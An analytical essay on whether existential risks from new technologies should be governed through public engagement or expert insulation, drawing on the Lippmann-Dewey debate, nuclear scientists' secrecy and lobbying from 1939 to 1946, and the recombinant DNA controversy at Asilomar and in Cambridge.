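# Public engagement or expert insulation in governing existential risk from new technologies

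## What is in dispute, and the terms used

A researcher who finds a small chance that a new technology will end human life must decide whom to tell. She can publish the finding, take it to the press, write privately to a minister, or ask colleagues in a closed meeting to check it for mistakes. Physicists working on nuclear fission faced this choice in 1939, molecular biologists faced it in the 1970s, and the people who build and study advanced AI face it now. Each time, some have favoured public engagement, which means bringing a risk to the attention of people outside the expert community. Others have favoured expert insulation, which means keeping the assessment of a risk, or the decisions about it, away from public and electoral pressure.

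### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of control from which humanity could never recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers did most to establish the term, defined existential risk more widely in 2002, as the risk of any outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The meaning of "potential" has been disputed ever since. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, a critique from inside the field, point out that Bostrom tied potential to technological maturity. A billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress would then count as an existential catastrophe, as would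 extinction in a nuclear war. Few voters would put both in the same category. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the rival definitions and finds that the concept is still not completely clear.

The narrower definition removes some of this difficulty, though "recover" still leaves open what people would recover to. Cremer and Kemp ask why a permanent return to life without agriculture should count as a catastrophe for someone who cares more about virtue, freedom or equality than about industry. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction is bad, but anyone who defines the risk to include other outcomes has already made some choices about which futures are worth protecting.

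Even the plain case of extinction is hard for ordinary politics to handle. Governments mostly learn to manage a danger after it has done harm. When a boiler explodes, for example, an inquiry reports, the legislature passes a rule, and insurers price the remaining risk. After an extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it, and Sundaram (2023) notes in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that even the best-funded insurer could not pay out.

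There are also no past existential catastrophes to count. Humanity's long survival limits how high the risk from natural hazards such as asteroids could be, but it doesn't limit the risk from a technology that is one year old. Cremer and Kemp report a best guess of at most 0.05% per century for all natural hazards together. For the coming century as a whole, they collect estimates of one in six and of more than one in four for an existential catastrophe, and of one in two for collapse or extinction by 2100. These figures measure different things. Journalists have repeatedly misreported the one in six, which is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe, as a chance of extinction.

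One dispute is over how much evidence a warning needs before anyone acts on it. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* opens with a remark by the astronomer Carl Sagan that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than claims with lower stakes. That rule is sensible for a newspaper editor, but a researcher with an alarming result might reply that waiting for excellent evidence is itself a gamble when the stakes are this high.

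Simple arithmetic shows how much the answer depends on values. If her figure is one in a million, the expected loss among the roughly eight billion people now alive is 8,000 lives, which is serious but of a size that governments deal with every year. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of ten million billion (10¹⁶) people still to come if humanity never leaves Earth. One in a million of those is ten billion, more than the present population of the world. The two calculations use the same science and differ only in whether people who do not yet exist count as much as people who do, which no experiment can settle. Cremer and Kemp also object to the method, because a large enough number of future people can outweigh any doubt about the probability. They suggest a threshold of plausibility below which a risk would not receive major effort.

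Future people cannot vote, sue or answer a survey. Someone has to speak for them, and both sides of the dispute have volunteered.

### Releasing, assessing, deciding

Arguments about openness often treat three separate questions as one: what information researchers release, who assesses the risk, and who decides what to do about it. A person can favor openness on one of these questions and oppose it on another.

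The 1975 Asilomar conference, on experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, is an example. Beforehand, the biologists involved made their warning public by publishing their worries in the journal *Science* and asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments. The assessment was much less open. Sundaram describes a meeting of some 150 molecular biologists, a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, with a few journalists present under an effective embargo. The agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. Scientists made the first decision themselves by holding off the experiments, and the conference's recommendations later became the basis for much American regulation.

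Nuclear weapons are governed by a different combination of accountability and secrecy. The US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, is accountable to voters at elections, but most of the information on which such an order would rest is kept secret from them.

"Involve the public" can mean sharing information with the public or giving it a say in decisions, and a person may support one without the other. A biologist may want to withhold the recipe for a virus because it is an information hazard, the usual term for a true finding that is dangerous to spread, and still want voters to decide whether laboratories should make the virus. Another biologist may publish everything and think that only specialists should judge what it means.

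### Kinds of engagement and insulation

Public engagement covers at least three activities, in which the public plays quite different parts.

Informing means telling people about a risk. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, gives the Doomsday Clock as an example. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Two years later the *Bulletin* introduced the clock, set at seven minutes to midnight, to warn the public how close humanity was to destroying itself. Readers learn what the experts think but have no part in setting the clock. Whether the warning leads to any decision is a separate question, which theories of agenda-setting try to answer.

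Mobilising means recruiting people to press for an outcome the campaigners have already chosen. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Committee of 100 both did this. The Committee, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell established, used civil disobedience against government policy.

In deliberation, people hear evidence, argue about it and reach a judgement, usually in a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot. Cremer and Kemp want policies for reducing existential risk to go through such assemblies before governments adopt them. They point to citizens' assemblies on climate change, which recommended broad policy changes and laws against ecocide. Whoever convenes an assembly gives up control of the result, so a campaigner and a convener can both praise public engagement but want very different things from it. Evidence that a campaign changed a law does not show that an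 assembly would have reasoned well, or the reverse.

Insulation varies just as much. Secrecy keeps information from outsiders. Closed deliberation excludes them from the discussion, though the participants may publish their conclusions, as the scientists at Asilomar did. Delegation gives a decision to an agency run by unelected officials. Many central banks are insulated in this sense even though they publish their data, reasoning and minutes.

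Each form of insulation has its own defence and its own dangers. Secrecy can keep a dangerous method away from people who would use it, but it also hides mistakes. Closed meetings let scientists admit ignorance or change their minds without an audience. They also tend to have narrow memberships, and Sundaram raises the suspicion that the scientists at Asilomar were heading off stricter regulation from outside. Delegation protects decades-long policies from elections held every few years, but an agency may come to serve the industry it oversees, which political scientists call capture.

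Cremer and Kemp argue most forcefully against secrecy. They say that governments have long used security threats to justify emergency powers, and that the threat of extinction could justify more than any other. Their main evidence is the United States after 1945, where the prospect of nuclear war was used to justify sole presidential control of launches and secrecy on a new scale. They also cite a study of natural disasters, which found more deaths under governments with more emergency provisions, after controlling for the severity of the disaster. The nuclear example is better evidence, though it concerns only one country. Floods and earthquakes are frequent and local, so a correlation among them is weak evidence about a risk that nobody has yet faced.

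In practice, people have often combined engagement with insulation. Russell, who set up the Committee of 100, also helped start the Pugwash conferences in 1957, where invited scientists discussed nuclear weapons in private.

### Input and output legitimacy

Whichever arrangement a government chooses, some people will have to live with decisions they did not make. A decision is legitimate to the extent that the people it binds have good reason to accept it. Political scientists call this input legitimacy when the reason is that people had a say, directly or through representatives they can remove, and output legitimacy when the reason is that the decision serves people well. For example, the officials who license medicines have output legitimacy. Nobody elects them, but most patients accept their rulings because the medicines generally work.

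Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds a third term, "throughput", for the quality of the process between input and output, meaning its efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness to consultation. A panel of unelected experts that publishes its reasoning and answers objections does better on throughput than one that only announces its verdict, even if both reach the same verdict.

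Defenders of insulation usually justify it by its output, the results it produces, but those results are hard to judge for existential risk. If an agency bans a line of research and no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether the ban averted a catastrophe or none was coming. If the agency permits the research and extinction follows, nobody is left to hold it to account. An agency for extinction risks could offer only forecasts, without the visible record of results that earns trust in the licensing of medicines.

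Input also has a gap, because a decision about extinction binds foreigners and people not yet born, and no national electorate can consent on their behalf. Voting still has value, but a majority in one country cannot settle the matter merely by being a majority. It therefore probably matters more than usual that outsiders can see the reasoning and challenge it.

### Lippmann and Dewey

The general dispute is older than any of these technologies. In the 1920s two Americans, the journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey, set out their views on what democracies should do when public questions require more knowledge than most citizens can have.

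Lippmann's *Public Opinion* (1922) starts from the difficulty of governing an "unseen reality". Citizens and the politicians they elect both vote on matters far beyond their own experience. To remedy this, Lippmann proposed a permanent intelligence bureau for each of the ten federal cabinet departments. Its staff would have protected funds, tenure for life, and the right to examine any paper and question any official. They would gather facts but make no decisions, because Lippmann held that an expert's power depends on "not caring, in his expert self, what decision is made".

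Lippmann's account bears directly on existential risk because such experts, in his view, represent interests that cannot form a majority, including "mute people, unborn people". He also warned that experts, who enjoy power like anyone else, would be tempted to "appoint themselves censors, and so absorb the real function of decision". He thought the only institutional safeguard was to separate the staff who investigate from the staff who act, with different recruitment, chiefs and, if possible, funding.

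Dewey answered in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He agreed that inquiry is work for experts, but argued that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve and acquire private interests. A shoemaker may be the best judge of how to mend a shoe, but the wearer knows that it pinches, and where. Citizens need to be able to judge what other people's findings mean for their common concerns, even if they lack the skill to carry out the investigations themselves. Dewey thought it impossible to say how well they could do this until publicity had replaced secrecy and propaganda.

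Later writers called this the "Lippmann-Dewey debate" and cast Lippmann as an enemy of democracy. *The “Lippmann-Dewey Debate” and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat* (Schudson 2008) shows that both labels are wrong. Dewey reviewed *Public Opinion* and its successor, *The Phantom Public* (1925), favourably in *The New Republic*, then gave the lectures in 1926 that became his book. Lippmann never replied. Lippmann wanted experts to advise officials, officials to decide, and voters to step in occasionally, mainly at elections. He did not propose that experts should rule. On Schudson's reading, he also did not think the public stupid, because he believed that everyone, including the expert, is an outsider on most subjects.

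Lippmann and Dewey therefore disagreed about less than is commonly believed, since both wanted experts to gather the facts. They differed over who should receive the findings and what the public should do with them. Under Lippmann's scheme, the researcher with the one-in-a-million result takes it to a government bureau, explains the odds, and offers no opinion on whether to ban the technology. Under Dewey's, she must also explain it to the public in terms they can judge, and hear from them what risks they would accept and for what benefit.

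Neither scheme transfers easily to existential risk. Lippmann needed experts who do not care which decision is made, but the people who know most about a dangerous technology are often the people building it. Dewey relied on citizens to report problems they experience every day, as the wearer of a shoe knows where it pinches, but they have no experience of extinction to report.

Citizens can report which risks they think worth taking, and Cremer and Kemp build their case for democracy largely on that point. They also claim that a diverse group will judge more accurately, which Dewey's argument did not require. For this they cite theoretical and computational work in which diverse groups of problem-solvers outperformed more uniform groups whose members were individually better. That work concerns idealised agents, so it may not apply to a panel of citizens assessing the risk of an engineered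 virus. They also note that democracies prevent famines, but voters know what a famine looks like because famines have happened many times, unlike existential catastrophes. Their evidence on public caution is more direct. Surveys find little support for using nuclear weapons, while many specialists complain that citizens are far too wary of nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The public may well be more cautious than its governments, but caution can be mistaken, and these examples do not show that citizens can tell a grave risk from a slight one.

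## Nuclear scientists move from secrecy to public campaign, 1939–1946

Leo Szilard made the first attempt to keep a dangerous finding in nuclear physics secret, and he wanted to keep it from Nazi Germany. He was a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to England, and he had been thinking about nuclear energy since 1933. He realised that if one neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei, could make a nucleus give off two, each of those could set off another nucleus. Such a chain reaction would release enormous energy. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another.

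The leading British physicists received Szilard coolly, according to *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based on the participants' papers. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the method he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting to profit from the patent, and believed that secrecy would corrupt science by shutting out criticism.

### Keeping fission out of the journals

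In January 1939 news reached New York that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. Szilard, by then in the city, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions.

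Much depended on whether a splitting nucleus released further neutrons. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group he correctly believed to be working on fission, and said he would cable if physicists in America agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. Joliot-Curie received no cable, and in March he and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission did release neutrons.

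The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but when Szilard and another refugee physicist, Edward Teller, outvoted him, he asked the *Physical Review* to hold back the group's papers. Once the French paper came out, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons each fission releases.

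On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The prominent British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support, as did a rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington. Niels Bohr doubted both that a bomb was feasible and that secrecy would work, but went along. The organisers also brought in John Tate, who as editor of the *Physical Review* saw nearly every important physics paper in the country, and they now needed only the French to agree.

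Joliot-Curie's group had several reasons to reject the proposed secrecy pact. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The group expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, and feared losing the money to develop it if others published first. They found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. The group also expected private manuscripts to reach Germany. Their first reply said the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported the Carnegie group's work. Szilard answered that this work concerned a harmless side effect. The French replied the same day that they would publish.

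On 22 April *Nature* published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true value is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries then started official research programmes.

Szilard's plan could never have hidden the whole danger. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, finds that in 1939 it was common knowledge that an immensely destructive bomb had come closer, although few people thought hard about what that meant. The measurements a government would need to decide whether to invest in a bomb were easier to keep secret.

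After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists mostly kept publishing. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to help restrict publication, and suggested paying young physicists who gave up the chance to make a name by publishing. In April 1940 an admiral attending the committee told him that the scientists could censor themselves if they felt it necessary.

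By then Szilard had begun to withhold research from publication. He had asked the *Physical Review* to hold a paper of his that concluded a nuclear reactor could probably be made to work. That spring Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard proposed keeping the absorption figure secret, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to agree. Szilard also talked Louis Turner of Princeton into delaying a paper that predicted the element later called plutonium, and with it the easiest route to a bomb.

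In June two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection published the first step of Turner's route, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, had meanwhile secured a committee on publications under the National Academy of Sciences, and he wrote to journal editors proposing a voluntary scheme. Editors would send him papers on fission, and his committee would circulate the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Those papers would eventually be published with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed without any government involvement, and within weeks American journals had stopped publishing sensitive work on fission. The *Physical Review* did not publish the papers it had withheld during the war until 1946 (APS News, 2024).

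Breit offered physicists much the same bargain as Szilard had, but he held an official position and was writing as France fell to the German army. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier.

The carbon measurement is the best evidence that self-censorship achieved anything. German scientists measured carbon later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart says publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. He is right to be cautious, since German scientists would still have had to trust the figure, build a reactor and then make a bomb, but withholding it had little downside.

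### The Franck Report

The American government then took over both the research and the secrecy, and the Army ran them through the Manhattan Project. Even a calculation of whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere was kept secret. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, the public learned about it only many years later.

By the spring of 1945 Germany was collapsing, and some of the scientists had begun to see secrecy as a danger in itself. James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate at the project's Chicago laboratory, warned in an April memorandum that the secrecy rules would become intolerable if they brought the scientists' conscience as citizens into conflict with their oath. The scientists had few official ways to raise such concerns. The secretary of war had appointed an Interim Committee to advise President Truman on the bomb,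 and a Scientific Panel connected it to the laboratories. Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory and sat on the panel, briefed his staff on 2 June. On 11 June a seven-member committee led by Franck, which included Szilard, completed a report.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, described themselves as a few citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that secrecy could protect the United States for no more than a few years. British scientists already knew the basic facts, the French could soon catch up, and Soviet physicists had understood the principles in 1940. In peacetime the project's staff would scatter to universities and continue related work. The United States also could not control the world's uranium supply, since the Soviet Union was unlikely to lack uranium of its own. Once other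 countries had bombs, America's crowded cities would make it especially vulnerable, and a larger stockpile would not prevent a surprise attack.

The only real protection was therefore an international agreement with inspections, which required trust. Franck and colleagues thought other countries would not trust a nation that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without warning. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, then the name for the wartime alliance. The United States might then use it against Japan if those nations and the American public approved.

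Their evidence about public opinion was thin. They cited polls in which Americans opposed using poison gas even to shorten the war, and reasoned that people who understood atomic explosions might object to those too. They could not ask the public about the bomb because it was secret. Garisto recounts in a history for the American Physical Society that most of the atomic scientists themselves at first supported the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and felt remorse only later.

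The report also argued for secrecy if international control was unlikely. In that case, Franck and colleagues wrote, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race sooner. The United States should instead stay silent for as long as possible and extend its lead. They therefore favoured openness only on the assumption that other governments could be brought to an agreement.

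The scientists had followed the rules, and their arguments went to the Scientific Panel, made up of their senior colleagues Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer. The panel disagreed with them and advised that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. In July Szilard and others addressed a petition to Truman, asking him not to attack unless Japan had first heard detailed surrender terms and refused them. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August without a demonstration.

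Officials continued to control what the public could read about this dispute. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012) describes how the Manhattan Project censored the report after Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted it, asked for its release in January 1946. The censors cut references to thorium, a possible source of bomb material, but they also cut purely political passages, including a warning that surprise use of the bomb could destroy the chances of an agreement. They also inked over a sentence, which Wellerstein later deciphered, expressing the fear that other nations would come to see the United States as a new Germany.

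### The campaign against the May–Johnson bill

The War Department drafted a postwar atomic energy bill while the bomb was still secret. Its lawyers wanted experts to run atomic energy with as little political interference as possible. The bill gave sweeping powers to a part-time commission, whose members would serve indefinite terms, and gave the president limited power to remove them. Military officers could fill the two full-time posts of administrator and deputy. Breaches of secrecy could bring up to ten years in prison. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill on 3 October 1945, with Truman's support.

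May's committee gave the bill one day of hearings, on 9 October, and heard mainly from its supporters, including General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Szilard and other scientists called this an abuse and went to Washington to lobby. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, May gave in to public and political pressure and held a second day on 18 October, at which Szilard testified. He brought a petition from the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories, whose scientists objected that the new agency would answer to nobody. Its security rules could hide the decisions that critics needed to see. This argument about accountability went well beyond the scientists' professional interest in publishing.

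The scientists disagreed about the bill. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found it acceptable, and that scientists at Los Alamos, where many were loyal to Oppenheimer, argued fiercely. But the wartime laboratories had left the scientists in close contact, and by the end of October the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington, where they would meet senators three times a week.

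The scientists also formed groups at Chicago and Los Alamos, as well as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which began with a small Washington office and one secretary and became the Federation of American Scientists (Drueding, 2004, *The Natural Business of a Scientist*). The law professor Edward Levi helped the Chicago group (Nuclear Museum). The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, joined the call for civilian control.

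The scientists made their case in the press and in their own journal, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which printed the censored Franck Report in May 1946. Their slogan, "No secret; no defense; world control!", summarized the Franck committee's reasoning that other countries would learn to make the bomb, nothing could stop one, and so only international control would bring safety. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported at the time that a few scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

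Before the end of November Truman had withdrawn his support for the bill.

### Who defeated the bill

Historians give the scientists a large share of the credit for defeating the Army's bill. Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, calls them a "formidable lobby" and says the consensus behind the Army's plan fell apart within weeks of their intervention. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says the bill failed because Congress, and eventually the White House, believed it gave the military too much power, an argument the scientists pressed especially hard. The National WWII Museum quotes the legal scholar Byron Miller's 1948 judgement that they were "a major political factor". Miller had worked in the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion (SNAC, *Byron S. Miller Papers 1941-1946*), so he was well informed but hardly neutral, because that office had taken a side.

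Its director, John Snyder, had told Truman that the bill neglected peaceful research and that a good law would draw on scientific expertise. The War Department had also made enemies by sending the bill to Congress without clearing it with the Bureau of the Budget. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill, and Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, saw a chance to make his name. Many Americans also distrusted standing armies, regardless of their opinion of physicists.

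The order of events supports the scientists' claim that they stopped the bill. The bill was moving quickly in early October, the second hearing followed their protests, and Truman changed his mind after weeks of lobbying. Snyder's objections closely resembled theirs. The scientists would have been much less likely to win without Vandenberg's delay, or without officials who had their own reasons to limit the Army's power. They also combined public pressure with private persuasion, writing for newspapers and dining with politicians. Edward Condon, one of the physicists who had protested at the hearings, advised the Senate committee that prepared a replacement bill.

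### The McMahon Act

McMahon introduced the replacement bill on 20 December 1945. It provided for five full-time civilian commissioners, encouraged the spread of scientific information and at first contained no secrecy provisions. McMahon exaggerated the difference between the two bills by presenting the choice as one between civilian and military control, since the May–Johnson bill had also provided for a nominally civilian commission.

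In February 1946 the press reported that Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet defector in Canada, had exposed a spy ring. Wellerstein says Groves leaked the story. Groves was not very worried about the ring, which had touched little he considered important, but the news badly damaged the campaign against secrecy. By April the Senate committee had added to the bill a Military Liaison Committee and a new category, "restricted data", which made information about making atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the commission declassified it. The House added FBI investigations of everyone with access, and made death or life imprisonment the maximum penalty for the worst offences. Truman signed the Act on 1 August.

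Civilian control was a gain, but a limited one, because the president could order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. The sources disagree about secrecy. The National WWII Museum credits the scientists with relaxing the restrictions on sharing knowledge, while Wellerstein argues that the Act was worse than the bill they had defeated, which would have let the commission classify documents as the Army and Navy did. Wellerstein's comparison is more convincing, because the Act made a whole subject secret by default. The scientists offered little resistance in April because their movement had lost momentum and they wanted some law that kept the military from taking charge.

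Because of secrecy, senators also passed the Act without having seen the agreements in which Roosevelt promised Britain continued nuclear cooperation. The Act cut that cooperation off. McMahon told Winston Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if senators had known about the agreements. The breach helped push Britain to build its own bomb.

### International control

The campaign's largest aim briefly looked attainable. In March 1946 a committee under David Lilienthal, a senior federal administrator, with Oppenheimer as its technical adviser, sent the State Department a secret plan. Under the plan, a United Nations authority would control the world's uranium and inspect the plants that used it, and no country would be allowed to make atomic weapons. Someone leaked the plan, the State Department then published it, and people came to see it as American policy, although Truman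 and his secretary of state did not much like it. The plan probably would not have gained that standing if it had stayed secret.

Bernard Baruch, Truman's delegate, presented a tougher version in June. Under it, the Soviet Union would accept full inspection and give up its veto over punishments for violations, while the United States would keep its bombs until it was satisfied that the Soviets were not building any. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, demanded that the Americans disarm first and that each country then police itself. In July the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific and invited the world's press and Soviet observers to watch. By September Baruch had told Truman that no agreement was in sight.

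Wellerstein doubts that any American offer would have succeeded, because real inspection would have required Stalin to open Soviet society. The Franck committee had assumed that only a lack of mutual trust could prevent an agreement. The scientists could pressure senators who read the newspapers and faced elections, but not Stalin. His physicists were working on a bomb in secret and started their first reactor on Christmas Day 1946.

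## Gene splicing and nuclear winter, 1974–1986

In July 1974 eleven American biologists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with DNA. Time's *Doomsday* likened this to the physicists' attempt in 1939 to keep fission research out of the journals. The comparison is only partly right, because Szilard wanted to hide results from Germany, while the biologists made their worries public and stopped the experiments. They did keep control over when and how to start again.

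### The Berg letter

The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues, found that some shared the worry, and postponed that part of the work.

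Splicing soon became much easier. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that cuts DNA so that pieces from different sources stick together. The biologists who were still there on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazard. They also voted to publish their request. The Academy asked Berg to lead the study.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) called for a voluntary halt to two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself independently, such as plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria carry. Berg and his colleagues feared that altered *E. coli* might spread widely among people, animals and plants, and might even make cancer more common. They had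 few data, and admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting of "involved scientists".

Nobody had the power to enforce the halt, and many scientists protested it. Everyone still observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

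### The Asilomar meeting

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg took suggestions but drew up the final guest list himself. He invited about 90 American scientists and about 60 from twelve other countries. A few lawyers also attended. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own and that the public had to take part. The participants received copies of the letter on the third day but never formally discussed it.

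Sixteen reporters attended the meeting, from publications including *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *Rolling Stone*, on condition that they filed nothing until it was over. They could tape the sessions to help them write, but not for broadcast. AI Impacts suggests that the organisers may have let the press in because they feared accusations of a cover-up so soon after Watergate. The embargo prevented readers from influencing the decision, but they could find out afterwards how the scientists had reached it. Much of what historians know about the quarrels at the meeting comes from Michael Rogers, the *Rolling Stone* reporter.

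The organisers confined the meeting to the danger of accidents. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia article, explains that they deliberately set ethical questions aside, which helped to justify leaving the matter to scientists, since only scientists could solve a technical problem. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the few non-scientists at the meeting recalled that when many of the participants met again 25 years later, they agreed that the original meeting had succeeded only because of its narrow focus.

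Biological weapons were the most serious omission at Asilomar. Many participants were worried about them, according to *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (South Seattle Emerald, 2025), but the organisers expected the subject to cause alarm and excluded it on the grounds that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered it. That was a poor reason, because the convention came into force only on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, 2025). The Soviet Union, which had signed the convention, was also secretly building a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

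Even on accidents, the participants lacked some of the expertise they needed. Most knew much more about genes than about how diseases spread. When one working group proposed detailed safety rules, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked which of its members had experience handling organisms that could cause one. They conceded that they probably had too little.

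The lawyers spoke on the third evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described the lawsuits that could follow an accident and mentioned that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started. The organising committee stayed up that night to write a statement.

The next morning Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, asked for a vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority agreed. With lunch approaching, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator, protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen and James Watson, who had signed the 1974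 letter but now wanted the moratorium to end without the proposed restrictions.

Under the statement, riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and "biological containment", meaning the use of bacteria or viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Scientists were to postpone a few experiments. An NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended, and in June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines, which ranked laboratories from P1 (least secure) to P4 (most secure). The guidelines bound scientists who took federal money, but not private companies.

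### Cambridge sets up a citizens' board

The first serious challenge to this arrangement came from a city council. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and announced a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified advertisements. The notice described the project as a renovation and left out the words "recombinant DNA", and few people came. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) shows that the public debate started with a disagreement among Harvard's own biologists. Some of them thought the laboratory unsafe and invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to a university discussion of it. In June 1976 a weekly newspaper ran a cover story on the dispute, and a secretary passed the story to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

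Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. At the council's hearings he warned that something like a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. He also asked practical questions that nobody had raised at Asilomar, such as where the waste would go in a city whose sewers overflowed into the river, and why anyone would do this work in one of the country's most densely populated cities. When he asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were in his own town, the dean said he would sympathise with the mayor.

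The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, and later extended it into 1977. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter the City of Cambridge (1976) received that August, Sullivan explained why he had rejected two ways of choosing its members. He wrote that a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would become a contest for the neutral votes, and that a board of scientists would not work because scientists disagreed and few of them had an open mind.

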